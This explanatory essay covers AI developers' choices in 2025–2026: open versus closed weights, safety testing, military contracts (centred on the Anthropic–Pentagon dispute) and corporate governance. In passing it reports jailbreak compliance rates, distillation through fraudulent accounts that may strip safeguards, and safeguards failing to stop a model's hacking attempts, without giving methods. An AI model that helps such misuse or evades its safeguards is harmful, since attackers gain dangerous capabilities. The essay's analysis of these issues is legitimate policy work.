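Zuckerberg's tone changed in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Llama 4 had disappointed users that spring, and Meta had just hired Alexandr Wang to lead a new AI division. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It withheld the weights and made the model available only in Meta's own products.

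Wang gave safety as a reason. According to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026), Muse Spark had set off internal warnings about biological risks, and Wang said Meta had many ways to reduce such risks in a product but that it was "much harder to do that when you open-source the model".

Meta's own tests support him. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model as "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards and "moderate or lower" afterwards. Meta relied on refusals, detecting people who repeatedly tried to misuse the model, and monitoring possible attackers over time. Detection and monitoring work only if Meta runs the model. The report is dated 28 April, so it appeared at least 20 days after the launch.

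At the same time, Meta expected to invest $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025, with much of the increase for AI. In July it released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened its first paid service for developers, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Selling access gave Meta a reason to withhold its weights that it did not have in 2024. But it had begun withholding Muse Spark's weights three months before it sold any access, so it cannot have been protecting existing sales, though it may have been planning for future ones.

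Meta changed course again in August. It published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg wrote that restricting foreign open models would not work and that the United States should try to have the best open models. But in September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

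By October, Meta was keeping some models closed and releasing the weights of others. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder as a closed model, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Three days later it released Muse Spark Open, which anyone can download. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks this is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, in which case Meta gave away a model it had already replaced twice. Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

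The safety reason is harder to reconcile with the October release. Meta said it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open models and run them independently, and that the model passed the company's release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). That training protects people who use the model as supplied, but it does much less against someone who retrains it.

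Meta could argue that the marginal risk was small. Its April report compared Muse Spark with an unnamed open model on the hardest steps in making a weapon. Muse Spark scored higher on the chemical steps (67 per cent to 53), and the open model scored higher on the biological ones (56 per cent to 50). Both scored 92 per cent on the practical side of carrying out a plan. If the October model was similar, much of the dangerous help was already free to download. This argument has the same weaknesses as a competitor clause.

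Competition with China is a more convincing explanation for the return to open weights. Lambert counts more than 20 open Chinese models that were better than the best open Western model until that week, when Meta released Muse Spark Open and the American start-up Reflection released Beam. Meta was losing the outside developers it had wanted Llama to attract. European law gave it little reason to release weights again, since the AI Act's exemptions for open models do not cover those that pose systemic risk.

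Muse Spark Open has conditions that protect Meta's sales. Companies must display "Built with Muse", and large ones need a separate licence. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million in monthly revenue, while Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports a threshold of $20 million in annual revenue, only for companies that sell access to the model.

Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This is better than leaving the decision to management, but Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

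### What other developers released, and how they tested it

| Model | Date | Weights | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Open | Very little at launch; more in a paper that September |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | August 2025 | Open | Tests on a copy that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous |
| Meta Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Detailed report, after launch |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | British and American government tests before publication |
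| Meta Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | Summary at launch; full report promised "soon" |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | Extra safety training; Meta's own release criteria |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Open | Hacking tests with and without filtered training data |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed | No technical report or model card at launch |

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. This left time for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, to test the model first, as their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. Kimi K3 did not take control of Chrome's JavaScript engine in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models succeeded in an average of 20, according to TechInformed. But its safeguards did not stop it from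 trying. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to Forkast.

Moonshot removed material on hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the tasks it practised on. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot announced the model in late October and published the weights on 4 November.

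The filtering roughly doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. At 81 per cent, the filtered model was still much better at hacking than the one Moonshot had published in July, which scored only 33 per cent according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The company says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak standard if the frontier includes models such as Claude Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use. An open model can be much less capable than Mythos and still be the most capable one a criminal can get. A stricter standard would compare each new open model with others that anyone can download.

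Moonshot's precaution is unusual because developers compete on scores, and Moonshot accepted a lower one. The model kept the general coding skills that most customers pay for, so Moonshot probably lost few sales. The prospect of regulation may also have influenced the decision. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that look for software flaws. Moonshot must have started filtering its data before the proposal, though it may have known the proposal was coming.

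Alibaba has moved furthest towards closed models. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was its first major model without open weights, and Jordamøn links the change to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba considered a middle course, preparing a licence like Moonshot's for Qwen3.8-Max. But Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November, is available only as a paid service, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). Smaller open models are due to follow.

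Alibaba says it has strengthened the safety of its latest models amid worries about people using open-weight models for hacking, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026). Those worries are unlikely to be the main reason for withholding their weights, since Alibaba's policy of withholding weights began seven months before Mythos made hacking an urgent concern.

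DeepSeek uses permissive licences, which let others sell its models without paying. Its founder's hedge fund has funded it, so it has needed revenue less than its rivals. It has also published less about safety. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

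OpenAI makes its money by selling access to its models, but in August 2025 it released the weights of two, called gpt-oss. They were its first open language models since 2019. Competition probably influenced the decision, since Sam Altman had said after DeepSeek's success that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. Altman delayed the release for more safety tests because, once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back".

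OpenAI's test addressed the main danger of open weights more directly than refusal training can. The company trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. Even then, the model did not reach the "high" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, and it added only a little to what other open models could do in biology. OpenAI was able to release the weights partly because it had stronger models to sell.

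### Distillation and bans on Chinese-owned customers

A developer distils a strong model by sending it many questions and training its own model to imitate the replies. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. White House adviser Michael Kratsios later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable, according to The Decoder.

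Closed developers have a safety reason to stop this copying. A copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if its developer publishes the weights, nobody can correct the problem. But the original's safeguards may also limit what a copy learns. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than at general tasks, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's classifiers may have blocked the answers it would have needed. If so, Moonshot seems to have soon found other ways to teach the skill, since K3.1 Pro scored much higher at hacking.

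The commercial reason is that a cheap copy takes customers from the company that paid for the original. The bans in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's terms look mainly commercial because they cover any competing model, even a harmless one from a careful American start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

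Meta's position is just as self-serving. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Zuckerberg defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which suits a company trying to catch up. Meanwhile, Lambert writes that the licence for Muse Spark Open also covers the model's outputs, which makes it legally unclear whether others can safely train on them.

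Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is better evidence of a motive other than competition. In September 2025, the company stopped serving businesses majority-owned by groups from China and other countries where it does not offer its services, wherever those businesses operated. It argued that they might have to share data with Chinese authorities and could help China's military. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost it the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Even $200 million would have been about 4 per cent of its 2025 revenue. Many of the customers it turned away were presumably not building rival models, so protecting itself from competitors explains only part of the decision. Anthropic may also have hoped to please the US government, which it was urging to tighten controls on chip exports.

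### The chip rule of November 2026

US export controls have long left Chinese developers short of advanced chips. Some got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

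The rule hurts Chinese developers whatever their safety policies are. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule came too late to influence the choices Moonshot and Alibaba made that autumn, but earlier chip restrictions may have done so.

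The rule could push developers either toward or away from releasing weights. A developer with fewer chips can serve fewer customers itself, so it has more reason to let others run its model. But if each new model takes longer to train, the developer needs to earn more from it. Moonshot's licence meets both needs, since American cloud companies can supply the chips and pay for the right to sell Kimi. The rule may encourage more licences of this kind while doing little to make open models safer.

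### Do developers close their weights when they need the revenue?

Alibaba is the clearest example of a developer closing its weights as it sought more revenue from its models. Meta fits this pattern less well. It closed Muse Spark before it had anything to sell, then opened a model after it had begun charging for access, and advertising still pays for nearly everything it does. Both companies now sell their strongest model and give away weaker ones, and Google and OpenAI do much the same.

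Moonshot is the most important exception. It depends on subscriptions and paid use, with no advertising or cloud business to support it, yet it published the weights of its best model. It probably did so because it has few other ways to reach foreign customers and because its royalties make releasing the weights less expensive. DeepSeek is also an exception, but because its owner has been able to wait for a return.

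Revenue therefore predicts which model a developer withholds better than it predicts whether the developer publishes any weights. Safety concerns would often lead a developer to withhold the same model, because the best-selling model is usually also the most capable. But when a developer replaces a model, the commercial reason to withhold the old one weakens because its commercial value drops quickly. The safety reason remains, because an attacker can do as much with the model as before. Meta published the weights of what was probably Muse Spark 1.2 within days of launching Muse Wonder, which fits the commercial reason better than the safety one.

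## Military contracts: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Meta's licence for Llama used to forbid military use, but Meta could not enforce the ban once it had published the weights, and researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted a Llama model anyway. A developer that runs its models on its own servers can refuse particular military uses if it is prepared to lose the customer. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted terms much closer to what the Pentagon wanted.

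### From bans to contracts

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all restricted military work. Each had relaxed its rules by February 2025, and OpenAI and Google relaxed theirs further in 2026.

| Developer | Date | Earlier position | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses | Removed those words; still banned developing weapons or harming people |
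| Anthropic | June 2024 | Same restrictions for all customers | Selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence; limits on weapons and domestic surveillance stay |
| Meta | November 2024 | No military uses of Llama | US defence agencies and their contractors exempt |
| Google | February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that breaks international norms | Removed both pledges; promised to respect international law and human rights |
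| OpenAI | February 2026 | No contract for classified networks | "All lawful purposes", with some stated limits |
| Google | April 2026 | No such contract for Gemini on classified networks | "Any lawful government purpose" |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) covered everyone who used its products, so intelligence agencies needed an exception. In August 2025, the company made its general rules on weapons more specific by naming some of the most dangerous weapons that people must not use Claude to develop, as *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* reports. According to the tracking service ConductAtlas, the policy in force since 12 November 2026 has further provisions on weapons and states that its bans do not exclude any industry as a whole.

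In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That sum would have covered about ten days of Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure, so compute costs do little to explain why the companies took the work. They more likely wanted influence in Washington and an early position in a market that could become large. Once one developer had agreed to work with the military, the others could no longer expect to keep AI out of it by refusing.

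### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had supplied Claude for the government's classified networks since June 2024, before any other frontier developer. It was willing to accept every lawful use except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company's contracts had never included either use.

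Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. A contract that allows everything lawful would therefore allow a good deal of surveillance. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

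The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon threatened, it would remove Claude from its systems and either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or force it to drop the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the Pentagon's later proposals made no meaningful concession on either limit.

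Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. After the deadline, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports.

### Two courts, two answers

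The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter Anthropic received on 4 March restricted only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Justice Department later accepted in court that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

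The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Anthropic (2026) records in its appeal brief that a federal court in California temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March and that the government appealed a week later. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and given it no chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she accepted the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless". She also noted that officials were still discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work, which made little sense if they feared sabotage.

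The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, it refused to suspend the designation because Anthropic faced only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", MeriTalk reported. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might change the model so it would not do work the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They did not dispute the California ruling, because the law in their case applies even to a company without bad motives.

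Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. As of early December, the request appears to be still pending. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it.

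The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse requests or can change them later. Judge Lin made a similar point in Anthropic's favour, finding Claude no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. If the September ruling stands, a developer negotiating with the Pentagon will have both a legal and a commercial reason to give up control over its safeguards.

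### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company argued that the agreement provided more protection than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer all developers the same terms.

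The contract wording that OpenAI published is weaker than its red lines. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main Pentagon directive on such weapons requires testing and appropriate human judgement, but does not ban them. OpenAI says that later changes to law or policy cannot loosen the contract, because it refers to the rules as they stand today. The published extract gives a date for that directive, but the sentence restricting autonomous weapons refers to law and policy in general.

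OpenAI also relies heavily on technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, under safeguards it controls, and employees with security clearance monitor their use. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Restricting models to the cloud is a real obstacle to such weapons, particularly where an enemy can jam communications, but a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle be controlled by a model in a data centre.

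OpenAI soon obtained surveillance limits close to what Anthropic had wanted. The original wording banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An amendment announced on 2 March prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, the example Amodei had used. OpenAI would also need a new agreement to serve intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Because the amendment covers only deliberate surveillance, it may not protect information about Americans that an agency collects while watching someone else. Even so, the Pentagon accepted this wording three days after Anthropic's deadline, so the dispute was probably about more than the substance of the surveillance limit.

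Google's terms are known mainly from anonymous sources because the contract is secret. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the company and the Pentagon agreed that Gemini should not carry out mass domestic surveillance or control autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google cannot veto any use. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

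| Developer | Permitted uses | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (offer rejected) | Everything lawful except two uses | Excluded | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Deliberate domestic surveillance banned; weapons limit depends on law and policy | OpenAI |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Stated limits, but no veto | Google adjusts them on request |
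| xAI | Any lawful use | No published limits | Not disclosed |

xAI's agreement now belongs to its parent company, SpaceX. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, describes it as covering "any lawful use", like the others. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complains that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about limits in these contracts, so outsiders cannot check whether the developers' descriptions are accurate.

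Staff had much less influence than in 2018, when a revolt by Google employees led the company to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the new agreement and that management did not give way. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that news of the agreement came out only hours after the letter. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in protest in March, but the contract went ahead.

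### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its equipment. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the Pentagon said it would not let private vendors dictate how it operates. *Anthropic and the DoW*, a commentary written during the dispute, quotes State Department official Jeremy Lewin as saying that the issue was the broader principle, not Anthropic's particular conditions.

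This is a serious argument. Amodei, unlike a president, does not answer to voters. If every supplier attached its own conditions, officers would have to remember which model could help with which task, and a model might refuse in the middle of an operation. But a company's right to decline a sale does not give it control over military policy, since the government can buy from someone else. The same commentary accepts that the Pentagon was entitled to cancel the contract and objects only to the punishment that followed. A developer also knows more than its customer about how its model fails, so Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons deserves more weight than its view of surveillance law.

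Critics of military AI object that Anthropic's limits were too narrow. Claude already helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Amodei called partly autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". Claude could therefore contribute to a lethal attack as long as a person made the final decision. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, because such decisions belong to the military. In a March statement, made during what he called "major combat operations", he offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon moved to another provider. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* treated the statement as grovelling.

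The critics are right that Anthropic's limits allowed many military uses. The ban on autonomous weapons also rests on current models being too unreliable, so Anthropic could lift it as they improve without changing its principles. Anthropic refused two uses, which is weak evidence that it is reluctant to take part in war more generally.

### What the refusal cost

At its full value of $200 million, the contract equalled just over two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation threatened much more revenue, because defence contractors and other businesses might drop Claude to avoid trouble. According to AllMind's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation*, the company's executives said while asking the courts to intervene that they expected to lose between 50 and 100 per cent of the revenue from some defence contractors.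 They also feared that total revenue in 2026 could fall by "multiple billions" of dollars.

| Possible loss | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue ($4.59 billion) | Share of first-half 2026 revenue ($16.29 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract, at most | $200 million | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Annual revenue under immediate threat, at least | $150 million | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| "Multiple billions", if that meant $3 billion | $3 billion | 65% | 18% |

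The last row is the most uncertain. The executives wanted a court to block the designation, which gave them a reason to present the worst case, and they spoke before the government accepted that contractors could use Claude for other work.

Hegseth's original announcement could have destroyed Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) points out that the announcement, read literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic, because Nvidia also does business with the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic's cloud computing, would also have had to choose between Anthropic and their military business.

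The executives said that one customer had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, another had paused a $15 million deal, and negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions had been disrupted. According to Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*, 1789 Capital, an investment firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

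Anthropic also gained users. Booth reports that on 28 February the Claude app overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Revenue is better evidence than an app ranking that business customers stayed. It more than doubled in the second quarter, which began a month after the ban. It might have grown faster without the dispute, though Anthropic had little spare compute to sell that spring.

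### Whether Anthropic could afford it

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. It had raised $30 billion from investors two weeks before it refused, and its revenue was growing fast enough to replace $200 million within days. But it could not do without its chip and cloud suppliers, and Amodei knew about the threatened designation when he refused. He was presumably counting on the courts, or on the government's own lawyers, to keep the designation narrow. Even the ruling that Anthropic lost confined the ban to Pentagon work. The company still lists the dispute among the risks in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

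The same contract was worth only about 1.5 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue and roughly 0.05 per cent of Alphabet's, so money does not explain why the other developers accepted. Google could most easily have given it up, yet it seems to have accepted looser terms than OpenAI did. Google had other government business to protect, and by April it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Fear of similar treatment fits its decision better than a need for revenue.

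Shared pressures therefore explain why all these developers accepted military work better than they explain the limits each one set. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, some of them defence contractors, so it had more commercial reason than most to compromise. A reputation for principle may have helped it with recruits and some customers, but nobody could have known in February whether that would outweigh the losses. Anthropic also kept its position for months after its rivals had signed, so its values explain this decision more convincingly than they explain most of its others. Any developer that wants similar limits now also has to allow for the cost of a government ban. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can impose one without proving bad faith.

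## Ownership and control: OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic was still a private company when Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. Since 19 November 2026 it has had public shareholders, who may be less patient when such a decision costs them money. OpenAI may list its shares too. Both companies have given some power over management to a body with a public mission, a non-profit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

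To protect a safety policy from investors, such a body has to be able to appoint and remove directors, because directors choose the chief executive. It also has to learn about a dangerous model before release and be able to block the release directly, since replacing a board can take weeks. Its powers have to survive the company's next funding round too. New investors can demand rule changes before they invest, and a developer that has already ordered its compute will find it hard to refuse.

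### OpenAI's profit cap and the dismissal of Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. By 2019 it needed far more money for compute than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. This cap was meant to limit the temptation to put returns ahead of the mission, but it was too high to have much effect on everyday decisions. Someone who invested $10 million would gain from growth just as an ordinary investor would until the stake had returned $1 billion.

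On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which was ready to hire them. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

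*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, so the dismissal is only partly a case of a safety board losing to commercial interests, as it is often described. The board was also poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, has said that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The board lost because OpenAI's staff and its main supplier of compute could carry on without it, and no clause in the company's rules could have prevented that.

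### The 2025 conversion

OpenAI's investors wanted the profit cap removed. SoftBank, which led a planned investment of up to $40 billion, announced in 2025 that the sum could be halved if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the non-profit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal authority over the non-profit.

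Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued, and OpenAI completed the conversion that October.

The commercial business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of them. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change, on several conditions:

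- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.
- On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the commercial board.

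On paper, this is the strongest safety mandate at any frontier developer. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

However, most releases don't require a vote by the committee. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group of staff assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee overrules it. The committee had this power in February 2026, during the dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but if it objected, the objection never became public.

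The foundation also has a large financial interest in the company it supervises. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) put OpenAI's value at $500 billion in October 2025, which made the foundation's stake worth about $130 billion. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

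The conditions will come under pressure when OpenAI next needs capital. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement because its structure had made it hard to list its shares at a good price. This is speculation, but OpenAI restructured in 2019 and 2025, both times because it needed money.

### Anthropic's listing and its five classes of shares

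Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set nine days earlier. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal. That was more than the $75 billion SpaceX first raised in its June listing, though SpaceX's total rose to $85.7 billion after it sold extra shares. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue.

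These buyers got very little power. Anthropic has five classes of shares and separates voting rights from ownership more thoroughly than most companies with special founders' shares do.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | 49.9% of votes on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
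| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters | No |

Class F, the founders' share, is the newest of the special controls. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no founders' share in the first, when the Trust was the only special control. Anthropic added it in a later draft. The founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the vote even if the company issues more stock.

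The prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They have each promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which weakens but does not remove their financial reason to favour growth over safety. Each founder kept shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so the remaining fifth would be worth about $4 billion.

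The founders' control has no fixed end date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the share after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The Trust can keep its right to appoint directors after that.

### Who sits on the Trust, and what it can do

The Trust is supposed to have five members with no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors, though the founders helped choose the first trustees. In a 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's outside lawyers described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. Christiano, one of the first trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

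*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the current trustees as the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty in late October. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, observed that the Trust seemed well equipped to judge foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to judge the loss of human control over AI. Thezvi likewise thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Trustees can consult specialists, but must first recognise when they need one.

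The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei or veto a model, but it can advise, and it can choose directors who might do either. Anthropic's safety framework gives the Trust other powers, such as requesting outside reviews. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pre-listing charter also required the company to give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

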